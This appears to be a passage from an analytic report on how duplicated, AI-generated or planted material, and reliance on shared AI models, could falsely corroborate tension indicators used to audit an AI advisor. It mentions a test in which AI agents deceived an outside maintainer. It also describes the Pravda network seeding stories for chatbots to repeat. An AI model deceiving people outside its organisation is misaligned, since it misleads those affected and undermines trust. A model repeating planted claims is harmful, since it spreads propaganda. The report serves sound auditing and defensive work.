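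Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's European division chief, said a German representative told him that autumn that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the German denied using that word. In December, one of Drumheller's officers argued that the agency shouldn't rely on Curveball, but an analyst from its weapons centre defended Curveball and prevailed. Drumheller said he warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy before Powell's speech, but both denied it. The WMD Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the doubts.

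This happened partly because nobody took charge of vetting Curveball himself. The DIA's human intelligence unit regarded itself as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. The analysts checked whether his reports were consistent and technically plausible, which they mostly were. But Bara's proof about the three analysts applies here too, since nobody can in general tell from a report's text where its content came from. The estimate then called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

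Drumheller first thought the German's warning about Curveball was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agency had other sources. The weapons analysts knew how much depended on Curveball, but they discounted the doubts about him. The Commission also noticed that criticism of Curveball grew milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA's hierarchy.

Even a formal warning could be overlooked. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that one of the three supporting sources was a fabricator, but it neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the source, whose identity was not always clear from the report. By July they were using his report again, and it later went into both the estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew of the notice attended meetings on the speech but did not realise that one passage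 came from this source.

After the war, investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors and relatives. Travel records confirmed that he had been outside Iraq when, by his account, he witnessed a fatal accident at a mobile plant in 1998. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA and the DIA then withdrew all his reports.

Better records of his reports would probably not have prevented the whole failure. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* describes the Senate committee's finding that officials shared "a collective presumption" that Iraq had forbidden weapons. They therefore took ambiguous evidence as proof, and the WMD Commission found that analysts attributed missing evidence to Iraqi concealment. Analysts with separate sources could still have made the same mistake, like the programmers who failed on the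 same difficult inputs.

### Reprints in event data

Ordinary journalism produces false corroboration even when no one forges or lies. News agencies sell one dispatch to many outlets, which reprint it with or without changes. The reprints are legitimate data for an index of press attention, because each editor chose to run the story, but it is an error to count them as separate clashes.

Two large datasets, GDELT and ICEWS, use software to find events in news reports, and both filter out only some duplicates. ICEWS generally removes a repeated story if the publisher, headline and date are the same, but keeps copies from different publishers, so an agency dispatch printed in thirty newspapers can enter the data thirty times. GDELT looks for repeated mentions only in the first 15 minutes after an event appears, although newspapers may update and reprint the story for days.

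In 2014 the statistics site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to study kidnappings in Nigeria after the mass abduction of schoolgirls from Chibok. The data seemed to show a steep rise, but much of that rise came from coverage of Chibok itself, which the software had counted as hundreds of additional kidnappings. The site had to apologise. News outlets update and reprint stories more often when many people have died, so duplicate counting is likely to make the data least reliable in a crisis, when an auditor most needs it.

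Software can also record events that never happened. For June 2019, the ICEWS event dataset contains 25 entries in which the United States and Iran fight with artillery and tanks in Washington, DC, all with the most hostile score on its scale. The two governments had only exchanged hostile words. An auditor who used these entries to check an AI advisor's warning about Iran would have found the warning confirmed.

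Datasets that rely on human researchers avoid many of these errors, but their counts also differ. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths from political violence in Mexico in 2021, while the Uppsala programme's UCDP-GED recorded 28. Their totals for all deaths in the Philippines in 2020 were 1,496 and 374, respectively. Most of the difference comes from definitions. UCDP-GED requires a known conflict between identified parties with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, which excludes most killings by unnamed gangs and anti-drug vigilantes. These differences don't make the datasets independent, because both may still have used the same false news report. Much of the criticism of the other three datasets comes from researchers connected with ACLED, who are not neutral, but anyone can check the faulty entries against the articles behind them.

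### From copied reports to AI

In each case, the people counting reports could not see the original source. The CIA had a foreign service's account of Martino's papers and the DIA's translations of German texts about Curveball, and FiveThirtyEight had rows of coded events. Examining the original could expose the error, but more reports from the same source could not. This took days for the Niger papers, but years for Curveball because the Germans refused access to him. The British claim remains unsettled because its sources are still secret.

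AI makes the original harder to find. A filter that matches headlines can catch a reprint, but a language model can give every copy a new headline and new wording with little effort. Newer tracing methods can detect some paraphrases, but not all. A model could also write a hundred versions of Curveball's story in an afternoon, whereas his hundred reports took 21 months of interviews and translation.

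Examining the original document may also help less often. References to an old constitution and a wrong weekday exposed Martino's papers as forgeries, but a forger with a language model could easily have corrected both. An investigator could use the same model to find such mistakes, perhaps faster than Baute did with Google.

But much would depend on how many different readers examined the papers. In 2002 and 2003 the State Department's bureau, the French technicians and the IAEA each judged the file separately and found reasons to distrust it. If all three had used the same AI model to check it and the model had missed the errors, all three would have endorsed the forgeries.

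## How does AI-generated material get into news and open-source intelligence?

Language models now write a noticeable share of what newspapers and websites publish, and image generators produce some of the pictures that reach newsrooms in wartime. Most of this material does not harm an audit baseline. For example, a weather report that a model drafts from official data does not distort anyone's judgement of a border crisis. The harm occurs when an AI-related error enters a source that several indicators use. An auditor therefore needs to know how much AI material circulates, how often it is wrong, and how far one false item can spread.

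### How much of the news does AI write?

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% a mix of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in all. The team checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

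Few of the flags are likely to be false alarms. Pangram's maker claims the detector wrongly flags about one in 100,000 human-written news articles. Some of the paper's co-authors work for that company, so an outside check would be welcome. The team also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT, and it flagged five (0.1%). Even at that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be wrong.

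The amount of AI writing that Pangram missed is harder to estimate. On a balanced sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. Machine translation also lowered Pangram's scores, which matters for an auditor who relies on translated sources.

The share varied widely around the 9.1% average. It was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. Weather articles had the highest rate by topic, and articles on conflict and war had a rate of 4.3%. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the share was 31%. If the ten newspapers behind the Geopolitical Risk index resemble the large American ones, AI writes very little of what that index counts. Event-coding software that takes in small local outlets would process much more AI-written text.

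More recent figures for newspapers are hard to compare with this one. AI News Audit's public log, *Updates* (2025), records the addition of articles up to 12 June 2026 and a rescoring of the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but it gives no new overall share. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a still later version of Pangram labelled 188 of 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026 as AI. That experiment compared detectors with one another, so its 19% is not an estimate for the American press and does not show that the share has doubled since 2025.

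AI-written articles were already concentrated in small outlets before these studies. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2024) classified more than 15 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 1, 2023, the relative number of machine-written articles rose by 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on sites known for misinformation. Large mainstream sites showed no marked rise after ChatGPT's release.

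Estimates of how much of the wider web is AI-generated range from 10% to about 50%, mainly because the researchers counted different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages of every age and language. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for English-language pages only. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked at newly published websites. The marketing agency Graphite, whose figures appear in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), looked at new articles and listicles.

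| Texts examined | Period | Share with AI writing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| New websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| New online articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | About 50% | Axios |
| English-language pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages of any age and language | August 2026 | About 24% | Visokay and colleagues |

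The last two figures are lower because they include pages written before ChatGPT was released. Among pages dated after its release, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI in more than a third. However, they report that only 10% to 15% of the sampled pages carry a date, and that those may not be typical. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 10% and 24%. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes, including AI text that the detectors miss, while the Pew team reported the raw share of flagged pages.

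The prevalence of AI text also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia or the European Union's, contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected ones. The Pew team found it on only about 1% of American government pages. An OSINT analyst who works from official documents therefore encounters much less AI writing than one who searches local sites for news of a border village.

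### AI help and AI invention

A flagged article may be accurate in every detail. A reporter who witnessed an event can ask a model to shorten their account, and Pangram may then label it mixed. Russell and colleagues stress that they can't tell what the AI contributed to a mixed article. They also checked 100 fully AI-generated articles and 100 human-written articles by hand. They found at least one hallucinated claim (a fluent statement with no basis in fact) in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. Typical errors were invented quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

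Dolezal and colleagues found a more reassuring result for the web as a whole. Across 33 monthly samples, the amount of AI text had no significant relation to the rate of false statements (a correlation of −0.19, with p = 0.27). The two findings are compatible, because 33 monthly averages can easily miss a modest effect, and most websites contain no news, so they have fewer quotes and dates to get wrong.

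Such errors contaminate a baseline only if several indicators repeat the same one, and people can repeat an invented quote as easily as models can. For example, a detector used by Russell and colleagues labelled an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* human-written, but the article contained an AI-generated quote that someone had probably supplied to the reporter. The share of AI-written articles is therefore a poor measure of contamination, because human-written articles can also repeat what an AI invented.

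AI text could also make an indicator read too low. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI text scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other websites (0.70 against 0.34). They sampled the general web, and crisis reporting may differ. But if models soften the language of a border dispute in the same way, an indicator based on press tone would understate the tension.

Until recently, people wrote nearly all deliberate falsehoods without AI. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. The share flagged as machine-generated rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in 2024. Because 2021 was before ChatGPT, much of that year's 0.93% was probably false alarms or text from older translation software, so the true share is probably even smaller.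 The study covers only text, and pictures have changed faster.

AI tools can also distort images of real events. AFP describes a case in which someone used AI to sharpen a blurred frame from a real video of a shooting, in which a man named Pretti falls to his knees beside officers. He was holding a phone, but some viewers saw a weapon in the sharpened image. The person who sharpened it may only have wanted a clearer picture, but an analyst who coded the incident from that image could have recorded an armed man.

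### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh, who checks footage for BBC Verify, thought the war might already have broken the record for AI-generated videos and images, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the New York Times found more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos of the war from a two-week period. Some showed huge explosions that never happened, and others showed protests by soldiers who do not exist. The total is a minimum, because the reporters counted only the fakes they found and counted each one once, however many people copied it.

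A much larger number comes from Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to one another's posts. Brookings counted more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI since the start of the war. Such notes had made up 7% to 8% of all notes for about two months, compared with 1.5% around the American election of 2024. The notes are accusations, and some are wrong, so they are better evidence of how often people suspected AI than of how often anyone used it. Many may also concern copies of one video, and the search terms included "bot" and "bots", which also appear in complaints about automated accounts.

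One fake imitated satellite imagery, the type of evidence that analysts trust most. Tehran Times, an English-language daily with ties to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar that Iran had supposedly destroyed in Qatar. Taipei Times (2026) reports that researchers identified the picture as an AI-altered Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain from the previous year. The post got almost a million views, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. An auditor who treats satellite pictures as a separate indicator has to know whether they came from the satellite's operator or from somebody's post.

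Fakes also reached newspapers through the ordinary trade in press photographs. An Iranian agency, SalamPix, supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, and other agencies took them from Abaca. The Dutch broadcaster RTL got its copies from the news agency ANP, and Der Spiegel from three German suppliers, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. Briefly's *Fact check*, a repost of an article by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), describes this chain. In the original *Fact check*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledge that the fakes fooled DW as well. The Decoder reports that Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung also published them. A picture editor could have received the same agency's pictures from four respectable suppliers, just as a reader in Washington could once find Martino's file in the reports of three intelligence services.

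People in the news business caught the fakes. Kaptur's *A Question of Trust* reports that the Belgian agency Belga passed on its doubts. ANP, which handles about 60,000 images a day, then examined the files and their metadata, found several signs that the pictures were not authentic, and blocked everything from SalamPix, around 1,000 images. It warned RTL, which removed the pictures it had used and published an explanation. Der Spiegel hired the forensics firm Neuramancer, which judged three of five suspect images likely to be AI-generated and found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth. ANP blocked all of SalamPix's images because it no longer trusted the supplier, so the block does not prove that every image was fake.

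The German agencies also blocked SalamPix, and Der Spiegel promised an internal review, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*. The warning helped the agencies' customers because it reached them through the same business relationships as the pictures. It might not have reached an analyst who had already pasted one of the pictures into a report. The DIA's notice about a fabricator failed in the same way in 2002, because nobody attached it to the report it concerned.

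There appears to be no documented case of one AI-generated item moving several tension indicators at once. The SalamPix case comes closest, since pictures from one supplier reached at least five news organisations. But the Geopolitical Risk index counts words, so a fake photograph beside a true article leaves it unchanged. The war would also have pushed every indicator up without any fakes. A convincing case would need a quiet period, a false item and a record of how that item entered each indicator. Outsiders can seldom see which reports an analyst or an event dataset relied on, so such a case could occur without anyone recognising it.

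A fake can also bypass the indicators and reach someone in power directly. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 an AI-generated video announced a military coup in France. An African leader believed it and sent it to President Macron, who could tell him it was false. The African leader might have been fooled for longer by a video about a country whose leader he couldn't contact.

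So many fakes circulated that people began to reject real evidence too. After an American strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, opposition media and Iranians abroad dismissed verified pictures of the victims as AI-generated. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that these people relied on impressions, such as lighting that seemed too good, and not on any forensic method. Brookings reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, also wrongly labelled videos of Israel's prime minister as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. If several analysts rely on one such tool, they will all discard the same authentic video, and their indicators will share an error that understates how serious events are.

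### Planting stories for chatbots to repeat

Some propagandists now publish material aimed at AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Much of the content is copied from Russian state media, machine-translated, and posted on sites that look like local news portals, according to *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). Few people read these sites. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) argues that their purpose is to dominate search results and get the stories into chatbots' answers.

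In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact one third of the time, often with a link to a Pravda article. One claim was that a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainians. Denmark's defence command said it had no such instructor. If the story had been true, Russia would have killed a soldier from a NATO country on Ukrainian soil, so an AI advisor that treated it as true could reasonably have raised its estimate of tension.

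The result is weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions. NewsGuard's analysts ask about claims they already know to be false, posing as, for instance, a voter or a worried parent. The chatbots therefore failed a third of the time on subjects about which propagandists had already planted a story. NewsGuard also has an interest in the problem, because it sells a product that protects chatbots against such claims. PISM has already misreported the result, writing that more than 33% of the *chatbots* repeated disinformation, whereas NewsGuard measured the share of the ten chatbots' answers that did.

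According to the Soufan Center, researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern attribute the problem to "data voids", subjects on which little credible information exists, rather than to deliberate manipulation of the models. On this view, a chatbot repeats a Pravda story because it found nothing else on the subject, and would have repeated any other story in its place.

Much of NewsGuard's evidence fits this explanation. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the Russian massacre at Bucha, which the world's press covered at length, all of them answered correctly except DeepSeek, which gave China's official position. Chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, where fact-checking is weaker. Separate tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre found that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in languages with few reliable sources, such as Gaelic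 and Finnish. The evidence for deliberate manipulation mostly shows intent. John Mark Dougan, an American-born pro-Kremlin propagandist, told a meeting in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", but his statement does not show that the method works.

Both explanations can be true, since planted material has the least competition in a void, but they call for different remedies. If the Pravda sites were the problem, developers could block them. Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda by NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, but they still repeated Russian stories and cited other unreliable Russian sites instead. If voids are the problem, more reliable reporting would help, and an experiment could test this by adding accurate articles on some obscure claims and leaving others alone. NewsGuard's tests cannot separate the two effects, because obscure subjects are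 also the ones that propagandists choose. The tests also date from July 2024 to May 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models tested, so the rate of one third may not hold for current ones.

The timing of data voids matters to an auditor. A skirmish between Ostrel and Varn would create a data void in its first hours, particularly if most local reporting is in a language with few newspapers. An advisor that searched the web in those hours would find whatever someone had posted first.

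### What search does to a repeated claim

Many AI systems answer questions about the news by retrieval. A search component selects a few documents, and the language model writes its answer from them. If the search favours one version of events, the model may not be given any other.

Suppose three local reporters describe the patrol at the river accurately, while forty websites carry AI rewrites of the false story about a shooting. If a search tool finds all 43 pages equally relevant and returns ten of them, an average of about nine will be rewrites, and there is a 44% chance that all ten will be. In that case, the model has ten documents that agree, but their effective number of independent sources is close to 1.

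In this example the false story dominates the search results only because more documents repeat it. The problem would be worse if the search model also ranked AI-written text higher for its style, for example because such text states its subject plainly and stays close to the words of a typical question. An auditor can test any particular tool for this separate effect by having a model rewrite a set of human-written reports without changing the facts, then checking which version of each report the tool ranks higher. If the tool ranks the rewrite higher about half the time, it does not favor AI style. The test has to include several search tools and several rewriting models, because a tool that favors one model's prose may not favor another's.

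Studies of web text give mixed evidence on whether searches are likely to turn up AI-written pages. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites are 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites are, so a query that matches one AI page may match several. But the effect on a search may be slight, because similarity was very low in both groups: 0.07 for AI-written sites and 0.05 for the others, on a measure where identical texts score 1. A search engine that ranks pages by the links they receive would tend to rank AI text lower, since Visokay and colleagues found it least often on the best-connected sites. That protection is weak in a crisis, because a page published an hour ago has few links whether it is true or false.

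Human investigators face the same difficulty when they use AI search tools. In *Evidence Poisoning*, written for OSINT analysts, Dekens lists ways that five sources can turn out to be "one source wearing five masks". A low-quality site writes up a rumour from social media, and other sites rewrite the article. Translators, or translation software, drop a "reportedly" at each step. Someone saves a page in a web archive, and the archive link makes the page look more reliable. An AI tool then condenses all of this into a paragraph that begins "several online sources", and another analyst cites the paragraph. Dekens doesn't measure how often any of this happens, and his examples are invented, but they resemble the documented history of the Niger papers.

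### When the advisor's warning comes back as evidence

An AI advisor can be the original source of reports that later seem to confirm its warning. On Tuesday, Ostrel's advisor rates the risk of an attack from Varn as high. A minister tells a journalist that "our latest assessment" is worrying, without mentioning that an AI system produced it. Newspapers report the minister's concern, a think tank cites the newspapers, and the newspaper index rises. When the advisor reads all of these on Friday, they seem to confirm its rating independently, although they all derive from it.

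Each step in this example has happened somewhere. NewsGuard has found Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbots to support claims that had no other evidence. The CIA plans to use AI in its analytic platforms, so assessments that a model contributed to will circulate among people who did not see what it contributed. Officials have always leaked and briefed, and the president's daily briefings on Iraq had a similar effect without any AI. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a test had deceived an outside maintainer, so an AI system can mislead people outside an organisation even if no official quotes it.

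A small calculation shows how the loop affects an audit. Let *b* be the number of points by which the advisor inflates tension on its own. Suppose that the news takes over a share *c* of the advisor's total excess, and that the advisor then adds a share *k* of the news's excess to its next reading. The advisor's excess *x* in week *t* is

*x*ₜ = *b* + *kc* *x*ₜ₋₁,

and if *kc* is less than 1 it settles at

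*x* = *b*/(1 − *kc*).

With *b* = 10, *c* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, the advisor's excess grows from 10 points in the first week to 14 in the second, and levels off at about 16.7. By then the news reads about 13.3 points too high, so an auditor who compares the two sees a gap of only 3.3 points. Compared with a baseline that took nothing from the advisor, the gap would be the full 16.7. The loop increases the advisor's bias, but the auditor misses most of it because the baseline inherits a share *c* of that bias, which corresponds to λ.

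The values are invented, and real ones would vary with the crisis. *c* should be near zero if the assessment stays secret, and large if a head of government reads it out on television. *k* depends on design, because developers can exclude press coverage from the advisor's inputs or make the advisor ignore reports derived from its own assessments. The second option requires a record of every time someone quoted, leaked or summarised an assessment. An official who leaks one has good reason to hide it, so the record will tend to omit the disclosures that most affected the news.

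## Are tension indices and analyst reports read through the same AI models?

Indicators can share an AI error even when every news story behind them is true and no warning has leaked. This can happen when a "shared reader", meaning one AI model or several similar ones, interprets the material for each indicator. Economists who build tension indices usually publish their methods and name their models, so an auditor can check these indices for a shared reader.

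### Two indices and one model family

The AI-GPR index is a successor to the keyword-based Geopolitical Risk index and shares an author with it. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) build it from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Chicago Tribune. A search first selects articles that contain at least one of about forty terms, such as "missile", "treaty" or "unrest". Of the 8.5 million articles from 1960 to 2025, 4.6 million pass this filter.

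A program then sends the headline and first 2,000 characters of each article to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with written instructions. The model returns a score from 0 (no geopolitical risk) to 1 (something like an imminent war). Film reviews, obituaries and anniversaries of old events should get 0 unless they mention current risks. Iacoviello and Tong add up each day's scores, divide by the number of articles the three papers published that day, and rescale the result so that the years 1985 to 2019 average 100.

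The LGPT index comes from *Measuring geoeconomic tension*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Ioannou, Prioriello and Durrani. They started with almost 20 million articles from French, German, Italian and Spanish newspapers, mostly from 1999 to 2025. They report using sixteen newspapers, but their appendix lists fourteen. Their software removes duplicates and near-duplicates, then keeps articles that carry one of eleven topic tags from Factiva, the news database that supplied the articles.

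Two language models read the remaining articles in turn. EuroBERT, a small model for European languages, estimates the probability that an article concerns geopolitical tension or the use of economic power between states, and the software drops articles at 0.6 or below. The team trained this filter on labelled English articles and relied on the model's earlier multilingual training for other languages. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then confirms or rejects EuroBERT's classification, labels the tension geopolitical or geoeconomic, and lists the countries involved. The index is the percentage of all articles that GPT-4o labels as either kind of tension. It doesn't measure how serious the tension is, and the instructions to GPT-4o list improving relations between states as well as worsening ones, so a successful summit might raise the index.

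The two indices share no newspapers or languages, and their authors work for different institutions and wrote different instructions. But both rely on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family for the decisive judgement, and when Iacoviello and Tong gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same articles and instructions, the scores correlated at 0.90. If these models tend to interpret a government's silence as preparation for war, an American index and a European one could both rise on the same day even if no newspaper had made a mistake.

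Several indicators from one project can also depend on the same AI model. The data page *AI-GPR Index* offers separate series by country, by type of event and by pair of countries, all based on the scores that GPT-4o-mini gave to the same articles. An auditor who combined the main index, the military conflict series and the series for two rival states into one baseline would have three indicators that all rely on one model's reading of the news.

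### Do the models agree with people?

In a paper they label a "very preliminary draft", Iacoviello and Tong ran GPT-4o-mini three times on 1,050 articles to check their scores. The correlation between runs was 0.99, so chance plays almost no part. They also compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. They conclude that the index does not depend much on which of these models scores the articles.

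That is good evidence against a quirk of one model, but it can't rule out an error that all four share. Comparing the models with one another hides any shared error, just as comparing an advisor with a contaminated baseline hides the bias they have in common. One developer made all four models, probably with overlapping data and similar training methods. Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform shift in the scores. If a model added 0.1 to every score, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the original ones.

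Human readers can reveal errors that AI models share. Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 articles themselves, using the definition and scale they had given GPT-4o-mini. Their scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.81. They agreed with the model on whether an article contained any geopolitical risk in 91.6% of cases, and the remaining cases were split about evenly between articles where only the model found risk and articles where only the humans did. The model's average score was 0.132, about 30% higher than the human average of 0.101.

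Most of that difference seems to come from GPT-4o-mini overrating real tension rather than from false alarms. The model found risk in 42 articles where the human found none, but it gave all of them low scores of 0.2 or 0.4. In the articles where both found risk, the published figures imply that the model's average was about 0.47 and the human average at most 0.39.

The human scores also help to interpret the agreement between models. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini and a second model had nothing in common except what the human scores capture. In a simple linear model, the correlation between them would then be

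r(GPT-4o-mini, second model) = r(GPT-4o-mini, human) × r(second model, human) ≤ 0.81,

because the last factor cannot exceed 1. The correlations that Iacoviello and Tong found between GPT-4o-mini and the other three models were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.90. If they used the same 1,050 articles in both tests, as seems likely, the models have something in common that the human scores miss. It may be a shared misreading, or the human may have made slips that the models avoided. Scores from a second person would help to separate these explanations.

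The human check is also limited because the people who scored the articles had written the instructions. It therefore shows how well the model follows their definition, and a flaw in that definition would affect both sets of scores. The 1,050 articles average about 16 a year over 66 years, too few to reveal a bias about one pair of rivals or one crisis. For the LGPT index, Ioannou and colleagues mention validation tests of the EuroBERT filter and print examples of labelled articles, but report no comparison between GPT-4o's labels and a person's.

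### Reasons to think the harm is small

An auditor could accept all this and still trust both indices, because they use established newspapers, whose editors stop many false stories before any model reads them. The newspaper survey by Russell and colleagues also found that large American papers publish little AI-written text.

The measured bias is also small, at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Iacoviello and Tong found that 13% of the articles the model flagged contained no geopolitical risk, compared with 21% for the older keyword method. GPT-4o, from the same model family, did not show the same upward bias. Its average score in their test was 0.10, almost exactly the human average, so the LGPT index does not necessarily overstate risk as GPT-4o-mini does.

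A constant bias does not create a false rise in the index. If GPT-4o-mini always multiplies the correct score by 1.3, it also inflates the baseline years that set the index to 100, so rescaling removes the excess. If it always adds 0.031 to the correct score, the index understates a real increase. For example, if the correct average doubled from 0.101 to 0.202, the index would rise from 100 to about 177 instead of 200.

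The choice of newspapers may matter as much as the method used to classify their articles. Ambrocio, Fungacova and colleagues (2026) built a geopolitical risk index from Finnish-language news, using both a keyword dictionary and a fine-tuned language model. The model matched human classifications much better than the dictionary did, and the resulting index differed sharply from indices based on English-language international media. Indices that classify articles in similar ways can therefore still disagree when their newspapers cover different things.

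These are strong arguments against expecting the two indices to be constantly too high, but weaker ones against expecting a bias that changes over time, which an auditor could mistake for a crisis.

### Biases that would create a false rise

Replacing the model is the simplest way to change the bias. GPT-5-mini gave the test articles an average score of 0.17. If Iacoviello and Tong switched to it and kept the old scaling, their index would jump from 100 to about 130 without any change in the news. They point out that such differences disappear after normalisation, but only if the new model also rescores the old articles. They could afford to do this, since scoring the whole collection with GPT-4o-mini costs about $450. Rescoring would be harder for the LGPT index, which uses the EuroBERT filter partly because running GPT-4o on everything would have cost too much.

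If OpenAI withdrew an old model, several indices might have to switch models in the same month. GPT-5 found risk in 33% of the test articles and GPT-4o in only 26%, so switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could raise both an index that counts labels and one that adds up scores. An auditor would then see the two indices rise together with no event to explain it.

A model's bias can also depend on an article's subject. Suppose that 10 of 100 articles in a quiet month describe ambiguous military exercises. A careful person scores each one 0.2 and the model scores each one 0.6, while both score every other article 0.1. The next month, 40 of 100 articles describe such exercises. The human total rises from 11 to 14 (27%), but the model's total doubles from 15 to 30. In the quiet month, the model's scores were on average only 0.04 higher than the person's, close to what Iacoviello and Tong measured, so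 a small average bias doesn't rule out a large error in the change from month to month.

Iacoviello and Tong checked for change over time. The correlation between human and model scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 in every decade, which makes a large deterioration in the model's ranking of articles unlikely. However, they don't report the difference in average scores by decade, which would show whether the model's exaggeration had grown. The AI index has been somewhat higher than the keyword index in recent years. Iacoviello and Tong suggest that the model detects cyberattacks and economic coercion that keywords miss, but a growing upward bias would produce the same gap. Scoring a few hundred recent articles by hand could test for that bias.

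Hindsight is another possible cause. A model trained after Russia's invasion of Ukraine may rate an article from January 2022 about troops near the border as more alarming than a reader did at the time. GPT-4o-mini's instructions are to judge only what the article states or strongly implies, but training data about later events may still influence its ratings. If so, the index would seem to give earlier warnings in historical tests than it can give about a new crisis.

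Keyword counts don't have these problems, but they have others, such as counting an article about a war film as news of a war. The keyword index has a correlation of 0.69 with AI-GPR when applied to the same three newspapers. A sudden rise in AI-GPR alone is therefore a reason to examine the model, and auditors can use keyword counts and human readers alongside it.

### Language models that code events

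Event datasets have a similar problem. GDELT Cloud is a commercial service that takes articles from the public GDELT stream but codes the events itself. Its *Methodology* describes software that groups each day's articles into stories and an AI pipeline that turns those stories into event records. The pipeline also looks for records of the same act by the same parties on the same occasion, which should reduce the double counting that misled FiveThirtyEight.

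The scoring has two stages, according to GDELT Cloud's *Event Coding*. A model picks facts out of the text, such as the number of deaths, and gives a reason for each. A fixed formula then turns the facts into scores. For violent events the magnitude, on a scale from 0 to 10, is

2 + 2 × log₁₀(deaths),

so a clash with 10 deaths gets 4 and one with 100 deaths gets 6. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the formula can't correct a death toll that the model misread. The company also coded the same 59 events three times and found that their magnitudes typically varied by about 0.36 points. It advises users to ignore differences between single events below 0.72. That test measures only random variation, since a mistake that the model makes every time would not show up in it.

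GDELT Cloud's *Subprocessors*, a May 2026 list of the company's outside suppliers, includes only one provider of language models, OpenAI, which receives article text for the data pipeline. An OpenAI model therefore probably codes the events, but the list does not include the model's name or version.

GDELT Cloud's experimental tension index, Atlas GPR, draws on this material. *Atlas GPR* calls the index's two main versions "independent lenses". The Events version measures how much of a place's coded activity consists of threats and violence, so it depends directly on the AI coder. The Attention version searches story headlines for words such as "missile" or "blockade" and weights each story by the number of articles about it.

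The two versions are not independent enough for an audit, because both start from the same stream of articles. They may also depend on the same model. Language models write the labels for GDELT Cloud's story groups, but the company does not specify whether these labels are the headlines it searches for keywords. If they are, a model that writes "strike" where the articles used "incident" could raise a measure that appears to use no AI.

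GDELT Cloud compared two generations of the model that codes its events and found that they differed by more than 25% on about two thirds of its country series. It now calculates a separate norm for each generation and marks where the model changed, so that users don't mistake the effect of a new model for a crisis. Many publishers of AI-read indices could easily do the same.

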